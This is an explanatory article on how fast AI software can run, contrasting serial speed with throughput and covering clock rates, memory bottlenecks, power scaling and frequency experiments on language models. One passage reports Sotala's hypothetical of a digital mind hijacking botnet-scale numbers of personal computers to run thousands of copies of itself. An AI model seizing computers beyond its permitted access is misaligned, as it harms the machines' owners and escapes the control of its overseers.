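# Running AI software faster: clock speed, added compute and the hardware limits on both

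## What it means to run an AI faster

The speed of artificial intelligence (AI) software depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose a program consists of one billion steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. A computer that takes ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per step finishes the program in ten seconds, and a computer that takes five nanoseconds per step finishes it in five. Both carry out the same steps in the same order and reach the same answer, so the second computer differs only in giving the answer sooner.

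In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) trace this property to the fact that code describes an AI completely. Any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run that code, and its operator can speed the AI up, slow it down or halt it for any length of time. The operator can also copy the program and the contents of its memory. Extra hardware can therefore be used in two different ways. It can make one copy of the AI work through its steps sooner, or it can do more work in parallel, for instance by running more copies. The two are easy to confuse because both increase the amount of computing done per second.

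### Ten workers, or one worker ten times as fast

*Serial speed* is how fast one running copy completes steps that each depend on the one before. *Latency* is the time from the start of one step to its result. Serial speed is the inverse of latency, so a latency of a tenth of a second per step gives ten steps per second. *Throughput* is the total work a system does per second across all copies and users.

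Suppose a worker needs ten hours to write each chapter of a ten-chapter manual. Ten copies of this worker, each writing one chapter, can finish the manual in ten hours. A single worker ten times as fast writes a chapter an hour and also finishes in ten hours, so the throughput is the same. If the job is instead a mathematical proof in ten parts that also take ten hours each, and each part builds on the result of the previous one, only one copy can work at a time. The ten copies then need a hundred hours, while the fast worker still needs ten.

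| | First part ready | Ten independent parts ready | Ten dependent parts ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary worker | 10 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Ten copies of that worker | 10 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| One worker ten times as fast | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a more everyday example. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person, with the gain depending on how much their search times vary and whether they find a clever way to divide the search. The notes conclude that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, since the group also loses time communicating. They consider one counterexample,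 that a group brings together different knowledge and approaches, but respond that a single fast system could try different approaches one after another.

That conclusion ignores price, and one computer ten times as fast may cost far more than ten ordinary ones or be impossible to build. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats the trade-off between serial speed and cost per token as central to running language models, and calculates how much speed an operator can get at a given cost.

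Most real tasks include some steps that can run at the same time and others that must run in order. The *critical path* of a computation is its longest chain of dependent steps, which extra processors cannot shorten. Engineers find it by drawing the computation as a graph, with an arrow wherever one step uses a value that another produces. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a geometry question whose answer involves identifying the coordinates of the points, stating the distance formula, and putting the coordinates into the formula. The first two parts are independent of each other, but the third depends on both. If the parts take three, two and four seconds (times chosen for illustration), one processor takes nine seconds. Two processors can work on the first two parts at the same time and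 finish in seven. A thousand processors would also take seven, because the final four-second calculation cannot start until the coordinates are identified, which takes three seconds.

The chain may also include steps outside the computer, such as an hour's wait for a laboratory reading, which faster computer hardware would not shorten.

### How a language model produces text

Most current discussion of AI speed concerns large language models, programs that generate text after training on a great deal of it. These models work in *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of words. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of calculations whose output is the next layer's input, so the layers have to run in order. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds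 it to the text, and sends it through the whole stack to get the next one. This phase, in which each new token depends on the earlier ones, is called *decoding*.

In mathematical terms the model treats the probability of a text as a product, which Jin writes out as

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second and so on, and the bar means "given". The last factor cannot be calculated until all the tokens to the right of its bar exist. Hence n tokens need n passes through the model in sequence, however much parallel hardware is available. *Optimus* (2026), a paper on serving language models, draws the practical consequence that the time for a response typically grows in proportion to its length.

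A model can process many tokens of user-supplied text together, however, because all of that text exists at the outset. This is how current models can take in several books within seconds, as Genewein and colleagues note. Their reasoning speed is a separate measure, because models reason largely by writing out intermediate steps, which is decoding. According to Jin, reasoning models routinely write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

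An older measurement gives a feel for the quantities. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports a latency of 29 milliseconds per token for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). One second divided by 29 milliseconds is a serial speed of about 34 tokens per second. The time for a whole answer is

time = number of serial steps × time per step

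so a chain of reasoning 20,000 tokens long would take 20,000 × 0.029 = 580 seconds, or nearly ten minutes. If the model had a hundred layers, that would mean two million layer calculations, one after another. An operator who bought a second set of the same machines and ran a second copy of the model could serve twice as many people, and each of them would still wait ten minutes.

Latency matters much more once a model is in use than during training. *All About Transformer Inference*, a technical guide, notes that only throughput counts during training. When users are waiting, engineers also have to watch the time until the first token appears and the time for each token after it.

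### What the hardware does during a step

The 29 milliseconds have to go somewhere, and several parts of the machine take a share of them.

The arithmetic units do the multiplications and additions. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and engineers give the rate in FLOP/s. The memory holds the model's parameters, which the chip has to move to the arithmetic units before it can calculate with them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move from memory. Large models do not fit on one chip, so links carry partial results between chips. The clock is a regular signal that paces the circuits, and the clock rate is its number of cycles per second, in hertz.

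*Inference Economics of Language Models* summarizes the model Erdil developed at Epoch AI, the research institute that published the summary. The model divides the time a pass takes in much this way, with separate terms for arithmetic, reading and writing memory, and sending data over the network. It also includes network latency, since even a short message takes some time to arrive.

These parts contribute unequally, and their shares change with the task. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research centre imec, attributes the difference to how much the model reuses each number it fetches from memory. When a model processes a long prompt, it uses each number in many calculations, so the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. When it writes a new token for one user, it hardly reuses the numbers, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Spreading the model over more chips can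 move the bottleneck again. According to *Scale a model on TPUs*, Google Cloud's guide to its own AI chips, a model no longer scales well once communication takes longer than computation.

"A faster computer" is too vague a description here, because doubling the number of arithmetic units barely speeds up a program that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

For the same reasons, serial speed and throughput conflict on a single machine. An operator can process several users' requests in one pass, called a batch. A larger batch gets more use out of each parameter the chip fetches, but the chip must also read each user's stored context, which delays everyone's next token. Smaller batches shorten the delay but leave much of the machine idle. Jin puts decoding at small batch sizes at less than 20% of peak throughput. The PaLM measurements also show the contrast, though for two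 different phases of the work. The 29 milliseconds came from decoding at low batch size, while the same system used 76% of its arithmetic capacity when it processed input in large batches.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument that software minds could benefit from better hardware is older than these models. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, starts from a hypothetical computer just powerful enough to match a human brain. Any computing power beyond that gives the digital mind an advantage, because it can move to a more powerful computer, while humans cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Nobody knew how much computing power matching a brain would take, and the estimates Sotala collected ranged from 10¹¹ FLOP/s for an efficiently designed AI to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a detailed brain simulation.

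Sotala separates serial from parallel advantages. A mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might experience two seconds for each second that passes for a human, and think twice as many thoughts. Even a mind only 10% faster would gain more than a month each year, and Sotala concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. That seems right when thinking time decides the outcome, but less so when both minds spend most of the year waiting for the same experiments. He also mentions the "speed explosion", a scenario in which digital researchers use each generation of computers to design the next one sooner.

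Sotala is more cautious about parallel computing power. Computers had been gaining processors more than serial speed, and he cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how the sequential part of a task limits the benefit of extra processors. A mind with more parallel hardware might not think any faster, but it might follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision, something like having a larger working memory. He points to the correlation between brain size and intelligence, within and across species, as a hint that this could make a mind more intelligent in general.

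One of his own estimates shows how easily throughput can be mistaken for speed. He calculates that a digital mind that hijacked as many personal computers as the largest botnets of the time (networks of machines under an attacker's control) could run 12,000 copies of itself, if each copy took 10¹³ FLOP/s and personal computers became a hundred times more powerful. On his figures, each copy would need about 29 computers. Together they could do enough arithmetic, but home computers typically need tens of milliseconds to exchange a message, and a mind that had to wait for such messages at every step might run far slower than a human.

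Bostrom's book made the idea widely known. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects, and from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Speed superintelligence corresponds roughly to serial speed, and collective superintelligence to throughput.

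Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since a thesis that takes four years would take about three and a half hours at the first speed, and an eight-hour day at the second is equivalent to a little over 900 years. His claim that a dropped teacup would take "several hours" to reach the carpet is somewhat exaggerated. A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, which at ten thousand times comes to an hour and a quarter.

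The factors of ten thousand and a million are illustrations, and the passage names no machine that could reach them. They also depend on the example being an emulation, whose speed can be compared with that of the brain it copies. A language model has no such natural reference, and the closest thing to a direct measure of its speed is the number of tokens per second it produces for a single user.

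In an excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom bases the larger claim on the same contrast as Sotala. He says that the skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain, whereas computer hardware can grow to the size of a warehouse or beyond, up to very high physical limits. If both authors are right, the hardware sets the limit on how fast a given AI can run. Their argument establishes that an AI can move to a better machine, but how much serial speed it gains there depends on its critical path and on which part of the old machine was limiting its speed.

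Engineers can make a language model answer faster by reducing either factor in the formula for answer time, the time per step or the number of serial steps. They can cut the time per step with a faster clock, or with more or better hardware, such as memory with greater bandwidth or additional chips that share the work of each layer. They can cut the number of serial steps by changing the procedure that produces the answer. Jin's geometry question suggests this is possible, since ordinary decoding writes the coordinates and the formula one after the other although neither depends on the other. Gains in the two factors multiply. Halving the time per step would cut the ten-minute chain of reasoning to about five minutes, and halving the number of steps as well would cut it to under two and a half.

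## Why clock rates do not show how fast an AI thinks

People often estimate how fast an AI could think by comparing a processor's clock rate with the firing rate of neurons. Biological neurons fire at most about 200 times per second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second (2 GHz), a ratio of ten million. Bostrom lists this gap first among the hardware advantages of digital minds, in the excerpt on AI Impacts. He adds that the brain can perform at most about a hundred operations in sequence for anything it does in under a second, so it must do most of its work in parallel.

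The ratio is easiest to interpret for a brain emulation, since each step of the program then stands for something that neurons do. Bostrom applies it to digital intelligences of any design. Even for an emulation, though, the ratio equals the speed-up only if the machine completes one neural step in every clock cycle. If a neural step takes c cycles, one after another, then

speed-up = clock rate of the chip ÷ (firing rate of the neurons × c)

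Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that one neuron spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. If transistors perform a billion operations per second and neurons fire a hundred times per second, the speed-up is 10⁹ ÷ (100 × 1,000), or 10,000. They offer this as a lower bound on what physics permits with specially wired circuits, not as a prediction of what fully simulating a neuron would take. They would be surprised if the decision to fire needed well over a thousand operations in series, but they know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors it would take to simulate.

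The firing rate is also uncertain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the average for neurons in the mammalian cortex at a few spikes per second. They also report that a single fibre of the optic nerve can time its signal to within a millisecond, which would suggest a rate closer to 1,000 Hz. A 2 GHz chip is several hundred million times as fast as a neuron by the first figure and two million times as fast by the second.

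### From clock cycles to tokens

According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024), Yudkowsky argued in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that processors run at 1 GHz and brains at 1 to 100 Hz, and that processors lack only the brain's algorithm. Erdil's objection to such arguments is that a chip does no useful computation in a single cycle.

Erdil uses the A100 as an example, an Nvidia AI chip with a top clock rate of 1.41 GHz, so each cycle lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds. Reading from the small, fast memory nearest the arithmetic units takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next level of memory takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the chip about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 cycles, because of these memory delays and the time needed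 to set up each operation. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic units takes at least about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 cycles.

A language model might have a hundred layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that have to run in order. The time per token is then

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

which allows a serial speed of 50 tokens per second, though throughput can be much higher. Erdil's count of two multiplications per layer assumes a design in which two parts of each layer run side by side. In the standard design they run in sequence, which roughly doubles the number of steps and halves the speed.

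The figure of 50 tokens per second is not a hard limit on serial speed. It assumes 100 microseconds per multiplication, which is the time for one that uses the chip efficiently, but an operator who wants one fast copy at any price can leave most of the chip idle. The smallest multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, and at that speed the same 200 steps take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. A large model on a single A100 would run much slower than this, because its layers contain far more parameters than the smallest multiplication does and the chip has to fetch them from memory.

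Erdil gave his calculation as the reason nobody was serving language models much faster. Measured speeds have since far exceeded his figure of 50 tokens per second. In August 2026 NVIDIA reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second, nearly 70 times Erdil's figure, on an NVIDIA system running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters.

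At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds, and a chip with a 1 GHz clock would go through about 290,000 cycles in that time. You can learn almost nothing about the model's speed from the clock rate unless you also know how many cycles each token takes, and that number depends on the model, the chip and the software.

### A circuit for every weight

An engineer who works on AI chips and replied to Erdil's post thinks that a speedup close to the clock ratio is possible. An ordinary AI chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a model has weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs), so it reuses the same units. The brain has separate wiring for each connection, and the engineer estimates that it runs at about 1 kHz, or a thousand steps per second. A machine built on the same principle would have a separate multiply-accumulate unit (a circuit that multiplies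 two numbers and adds the result to a running total) for every weight.

The engineer calculates from the peak arithmetic rate of the H100, the A100's successor, that it has about 564,000 such units. A model with 175 billion weights would need 310,000 times as many, which would take roughly 310 square metres of silicon if each chip has an area of about 1,000 square millimetres, the round figure Erdil uses. At the H100's clock rate of 1.755 GHz, the engineer expects the model to run one to two million times faster than the brain.

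That assumes one layer per clock cycle. In a later comment, the engineer allows about ten cycles per layer and finds that a million-fold speed-up would then need a clock rate of 6 to 10 GHz. At the H100's actual clock rate, ten cycles per layer would give a speed-up of about 175,000-fold.

Erdil answered that the machine would be too large to keep a common clock. He considered a single die (one continuous piece of silicon) with 10¹⁵ units, which would cover about two square kilometres. No signal travels faster than light, so if the clock signal has to cross one kilometre in each cycle, the clock rate can be at most

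300,000 kilometres per second ÷ 1 kilometre = 300,000 cycles per second

or 300 kHz. This is only 300 times the brain's rate on the engineer's estimate. Since the layers have to run in order, he added, even this machine could not run the whole model in a single cycle.

The limit of 300 kHz depends heavily on the size Erdil chose. The engineer's 310 square metres would form a square less than 18 metres across. Dividing the speed of light by that width gives a limit of about 17 MHz, or 17,000 times the brain's rate.

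The engineer replied that nobody would build it as one die with one clock. Instead, each of ten thousand dies could have its own clock, with a cluster of dies computing each layer and optical links connecting the clusters. Another comment noted that signals would then take more cycles to travel between regions, which would delay each token in much the same way. Both points seem right. Separate clocks let each circuit run at full speed, but the travel time between circuits is still part of the critical path.

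The design is also wasteful if the aim is a single fast mind. With a hundred layers, only about one circuit in a hundred is working on a given user's token at any moment. The engineer would use the others by feeding in new inputs on every cycle. For a language model, these inputs would have to come from other users, so this raises throughput but not serial speed.

Erdil called the proposal "quite speculative". The engineer did not expect anyone to build it soon either, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and power. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by Gwern, considers a similar approach that combines wiring the model's weights permanently into a chip with smaller models, terser output and faster clocks. Gwern would not be surprised if these changes together cut one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. Even this optimistic guess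 is a 150-fold speedup, far smaller than the ratio of clock rates, which is in the millions.

Another defence of the clock comparison is based on power density. One commenter estimates that a high-end processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with 0.01 for a brain, and argues that chip designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster. If so, the brain is far from any physical limit on speed, and a machine could run the same computations much faster. This is a good reason to expect fast AI eventually, but it doesn't establish how many cycles a machine would need for each thought.

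### Words, arithmetic and finished tasks

A more direct approach is to compare what people and models produce. The best-measured human rate is for reading. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute silently and read aloud at 183. Most adults read non-fiction silently at between 175 and 300 words per minute, according to Education Progress.

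Speaking and typing are slower still. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives 125 to 175 words per minute for natural speech and 40 to 80 for skilled typing, with most office workers closer to 40. Zheng and Meister use 160 for a presentation that listeners can follow comfortably and 120 for an advanced typist.

Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* uses a rate of 380 words per minute for thinking. It also gives an average of 1.33 tokens per English word, so all these rates can be put on one scale.

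| Human activity | Words per minute | Equivalent tokens per second | Speed-up at 50 tokens per second | Speed-up at 3,431 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, office worker | 40 | 0.9 | 56 | 3,900 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 2.7 | 19 | 1,300 |
| Presenting aloud | 160 | 3.5 | 14 | 970 |
| Reading silently | 238 | 5.3 | 9 | 650 |
| Thinking | 380 | 8.4 | 6 | 410 |

Erdil describes 50 tokens per second as "not too far from human reading speed", but it is about nine times the average. In the comments, he instead compares the model's 20 words per second with a fast typist's one. He also accepts there that AIs can think faster than humans, though not ten million times faster.

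Which row of the table to compare a model with depends on what the model is doing. When a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, the closest human activity is thinking. The rate for thinking is the least certain in the table, because people do much of their thinking without words. In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words per minute, almost exactly his figure for human thought. He predicted that models in 2030 would be five times as fast as people, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. The 2026 measurement is already far above that range, although it is for a model much smaller than the largest ones.

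Estimates of human speed in bits per second depend on how the information is counted. Zheng and Meister calculate 10 bits per second for an advanced typist, who produces two words per second at five characters per word and about one bit per character, because English is so predictable. They find similar rates for memorizing playing cards and for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls this figure contested and gives about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives only 13 for English conversation, a third of that rate, because it accounts for how well the earlier words predict the next one.

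Comparing chips and brains by arithmetic operations per second gives a very different result from comparing them by clock rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Other estimates are far higher. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* responds to one by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, who arrived at 10²¹ FLOP/s and considered even that too low. Matching a brain would take roughly one H100 by Carlsmith's figure and a million by Dettmers's, and each H100 draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20.

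Erdil prefers this kind of comparison. He estimates that a large language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than humans. But FLOP/s measures throughput, and a person whose brain could do the arithmetic for 10,000 tokens per second still types only a word or two each second. One commenter also objected that a chip's FLOP/s can be used for any calculation, whereas the brain's are an estimate of its internal activity. Another process might produce the same thoughts with much less arithmetic.

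Thinking faster usually means finishing the same task sooner at the same quality. Careful measurements of this are hard to find, and the examples in the discussion below Erdil's post are rough estimates. Erdil estimates that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit whole numbers, but only about twenty times faster at writing text. Computers can also be slower than people. Erdil says that in 1997 an ordinary computer could match the best human chess players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, since personal computers had little memory and humans searched more selectively.

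Differences in quality also make speeds hard to compare. A program that prints random tokens can be extremely fast. Erdil notes that GPT-4 took longer per token than its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, but was the better choice for a difficult problem. Steinhardt similarly suggests thinking of a future model as a "sped-up worker" with an unusual mix of skills rather than as a sped-up human.

The speedup is different again for tasks that involve the physical world. The chip engineer imagines an AI that does ten years' worth of engine design in a day, and a factory that then needs a month to build the prototypes and another month to test them. Ten such rounds take about 20 months, compared with 100 years for human designers. The AI thinks more than 3,000 times faster than the humans but finishes the engine about 60 times faster.

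## Raising the clock frequency

Raising the clock rate is the most direct way to speed up a processor. Each circuit finishes its work sooner, so a chain of dependent steps does too. Extra processors cannot speed up such a chain. From the mid-1980s until about the end of 2004, rising clock rates were the main reason ordinary processors got faster. Clock rates have risen slowly since then, because a faster clock produces more heat than a chip can easily get rid of.

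### What sets the length of a cycle

A processor holds its intermediate values in small stores called registers. Between one register and the next, signals pass through a series of transistors, which act as switches and together carry out an operation such as an addition. At each tick of the clock, the registers take in the values that have reached them. A cycle therefore has to last long enough for the slowest signal on the chip to get from one register to the next:

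shortest cycle = switching time of the transistors + travel time along the wires + time the register needs to store the value

Suppose the slowest path has 15 switching stages that take 15 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) each, the wires add 150 picoseconds and the register adds another 25. The cycle cannot be shorter than 225 + 150 + 25 = 400 picoseconds, which limits the clock to 2.5 GHz.

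Designers can also raise the clock rate by putting an extra register halfway along the path. Each half of the path then takes 187.5 + 25 = 212.5 picoseconds, so the clock can run at 4.7 GHz. The circuit can start a new addition in every cycle, so its throughput almost doubles. But each addition now takes two cycles, or 425 picoseconds, so a program in which every addition needs the result of the previous one would run about 6% slower than before.

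The standard formula for how long a program takes includes this effect:

run time = number of instructions × average cycles per instruction × length of a cycle

A faster clock shortens each cycle, but it can also increase the number of cycles per instruction. If a read from memory takes 100 nanoseconds regardless of the processor's clock, the processor waits 250 cycles at 2.5 GHz and 500 cycles at 5 GHz. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) shows this effect for a modelled AI chip running a language model. Above 400 MHz, a faster clock did not shorten decoding, because the chip spent the extra cycles waiting for memory.

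### The cost in power

A transistor uses energy when it switches, because it has to charge or discharge the wires and transistors connected to it. The power that a chip uses for switching is

P = a C V² f

where a is the fraction of the circuits that switch in a typical cycle, C is their total capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate.

At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock rate doubles the power. A chip near its top speed, however, needs more voltage to run at a higher clock rate, because transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, power grows with the cube of the clock rate. *GreenLLM* (2025), a paper on saving energy when serving language models, also uses this cubic approximation.

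For example, take a chip with aC = 200 nanofarads that runs at 1 volt and 2 GHz. It uses

200 × 10⁻⁹ × 1² × 2 × 10⁹ = 400 watts

At 2 volts and 4 GHz, the chip would use 3,200 watts, eight times as much. A program limited only by the speed of the circuits would finish in half the time, so it would use four times the energy. In practice, 2 volts would probably destroy a modern chip because its transistors have very thin insulation.

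An operator with 3,200 watts could instead run eight of the original chips. Together they would have eight times the throughput of one chip, while the chip with the doubled clock would have only twice the throughput, but each would still run serial work at the original speed. The cube law also makes slower chips more efficient. A chip at 80% of its normal clock rate uses about 51% of its normal power, so two such chips do 1.6 times the work of one full-speed chip for about the same power. This is a large part of why AI chips have thousands of arithmetic units at moderate clock rates rather than a few very fast ones.

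The cube law applies only to the switching power of the circuits that follow the clock. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that reducing an Nvidia H200's clock rate about fivefold during decoding cut its power only about 1.5-fold. Memory and other parts of the chip use power regardless of the core clock rate.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For decades, manufacturers avoided most of this cost by making transistors smaller. A 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues showed why. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor k, its capacitance also falls by k, and it works at a voltage lower by k. It can switch k times as fast. Its power changes by a factor of

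(1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k²

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, it can switch k times faster and its power use falls by k². Its area also shrinks by k², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, a new generation of chips could have about twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

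Raising the clock frequency depended on the voltage falling with each generation of chips, which became impossible because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, but a small leakage current flows even below it. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers also have to lower the threshold. At room temperature, lowering it by roughly 60 to 100 millivolts, depending on the transistor, increases the leakage tenfold. In older chips the leakage was too small to matter, but by the early 2000s it was a substantial part of the total power. Designers could no longer lower the threshold much, so supply voltages stopped falling in step with transistor size at around one volt.

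If k = 1.4, the voltage stays fixed and the clock rate rises by 40%, power per transistor no longer falls, so twice as many transistors in the same area produce twice the heat. Designers kept adding transistors but mostly stopped raising the clock rate.

| Year | Processor | Top clock rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 5 MHz |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 66 MHz |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium III | 1 GHz |
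| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2023 | Intel Core i9-14900KF | 6 GHz |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 (AI chip) | 1.41 GHz |
| 2021 | AMD MI250X (AI chip) | 1.7 GHz |
| 2023 | AMD MI300X (AI chip) | 2.1 GHz |
| 2026 | AMD MI455X (AI chip) | 2.4 GHz |

The clock rates of Intel's processors rose 58-fold in the eleven years before 2004 and about 1.6-fold in the nineteen years after. AMD's specifications for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026, list the same top clock rate as the hardware news site Wccftech lists for AMD's previous generation, the MI350X.

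AI chips have improved much more in work per cycle than in clock speed. In Wccftech's table, the MI300X does nearly seven times as many 8-bit operations per second as the MI250X, with a clock rate only 24% higher. The matrix units in Nvidia's Rubin chips do twice as much work per cycle as before, according to the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research. More work per cycle helps when there are enough independent multiplications to fill the units, but it does little to speed up a chain of small operations in which each depends on the previous one.

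### Overclocking and dark silicon

Hobbyists who overclock processors, or run them above their rated speed, give an idea of how much faster silicon chips can run. In May 2026, *9206 MHz* (Hofer, 2026) reported the highest clock rate ever measured on a commercially available processor. A Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx ran one core of an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9,206 MHz, about one and a half times its normal maximum.

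The record was set under conditions that are impractical for a data centre. According to heise online's *Record clock speed*, wytiwx cooled the chip with liquid helium, which boils at −269 °C. Cold helps because it reduces leakage and the resistance of the wires. Overclockers choose such a chip from dozens or even hundreds of samples, and the core has to hold the speed only briefly. Only seven of the chip's eight large cores were active, and the small cores appear to have been switched off. The memory was also comparatively slow, since the record depends only on the clock rate, not the work done.

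Better cooling has given only small gains recently. HWCooling's *Breakthrough overclocking record* reports an earlier helium-cooled record of 9.009 GHz, with the chip at −250.2 °C. A team that included Plaisier (2024) reached 9.1 GHz in March 2024. The 2026 record is only about 2% above the 9.009 GHz record. Colder silicon still takes time to switch and to send signals along its wires, though superconducting or optical switches might behave differently.

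In an ordinary data centre, the heat limit can also keep a chip from using all its circuits at full speed. *Dark silicon* is the part of a chip that must stay off at any given moment because powering every circuit at the normal voltage would exceed the power limit. It results from the end of Dennard scaling, since each generation fits more transistors into an area that can shed only a limited amount of heat. In 2011, researchers projected that up to 50–80% of a chip might have to stay dark at the 8-nanometre generation, depending on the design, the cooling and the program. Designers can add specialized circuits that run at different times, or run more of the chip at a lower clock rate.

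The H200 tests by Ma and colleagues show the second response in practice. Their computing centre limits each chip to 600 watts. When the chip processed a prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, it ran the large matrix multiplications at only 1.5–1.6 GHz. It ran lighter operations at close to its maximum of 1.98 GHz. An AI chip may therefore be unable to sustain its advertised clock rate during its heaviest work.

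### Language models at different clock rates

Researchers have tested how much a language model's speed depends on the clock rate by running the same model on the same GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) at several clock settings, usually to find ways to save energy. A GPU has a core clock, which paces its arithmetic units, and a separate memory clock, which helps determine its memory bandwidth. Most of these experiments change only the core clock. The researchers also distinguish decoding from *prefill*, the phase in which the model processes the prompt.

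*Energy-Efficient LLM Serving via Disaggregated Attention–FFN and Flexible Frequency Scaling* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two main parts of each layer separately. The attention part uses information from the earlier text, and the feed-forward part processes each token with large matrix multiplications. The tests ran each part across four Nvidia A800 chips, with 64 requests per batch. Raising the core clock from 210 to 1,410 MHz, a factor of 6.7, affected the two parts very differently.

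| Part of the work | Reduction in time | Speed-up from a 6.7 times faster clock | Estimated speed-up from doubling the clock again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, feed-forward | 83.4% | 6.0 | 1.78 |
| Prefill, attention | 60.5% | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Decoding, feed-forward | 71.5% | 3.5 | 1.28 |
| Decoding, attention | 33.0% | 1.5 | 1.05 |

The last column is a rough calculation from their results, which treats the time for each part as

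time = cycles of computing ÷ clock rate + time spent waiting

For attention during decoding, the measured 33% drop implies that waiting took up about 61% of the original time at 210 MHz. At 1,410 MHz, computing took so little time that waiting made up 91% of the total. Doubling the clock rate again would halve the other 9%, a gain of about 5%, but would raise switching power eightfold under the cube law. A chip that computes and fetches data at the same time might gain even less.

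During decoding, feed-forward work gains more from a faster clock because a batch of 64 uses each parameter for 64 users at once. The benefit therefore depends on both the phase and how many people share the machine. Across the batch sizes and chip counts that Hu and colleagues tested, going from the slowest to the fastest clock setting cut attention time by 7% to 84%.

Ma and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a single user who wants a fast answer. They ran five models of about four billion parameters on one H200, at core clocks from 390 to 1,980 MHz, with the memory at its normal speed. With one request and an output of about 1,000 tokens, the models with standard attention decoded about as fast at roughly 780 MHz as at higher clocks, but slowed down at 390 MHz. The models with other designs didn't slow down even at 390 MHz. At 780 MHz, the chip used 21–32% less energy for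 outputs of this length, and the models lost about 1% of their speed or less in nearly all cases.

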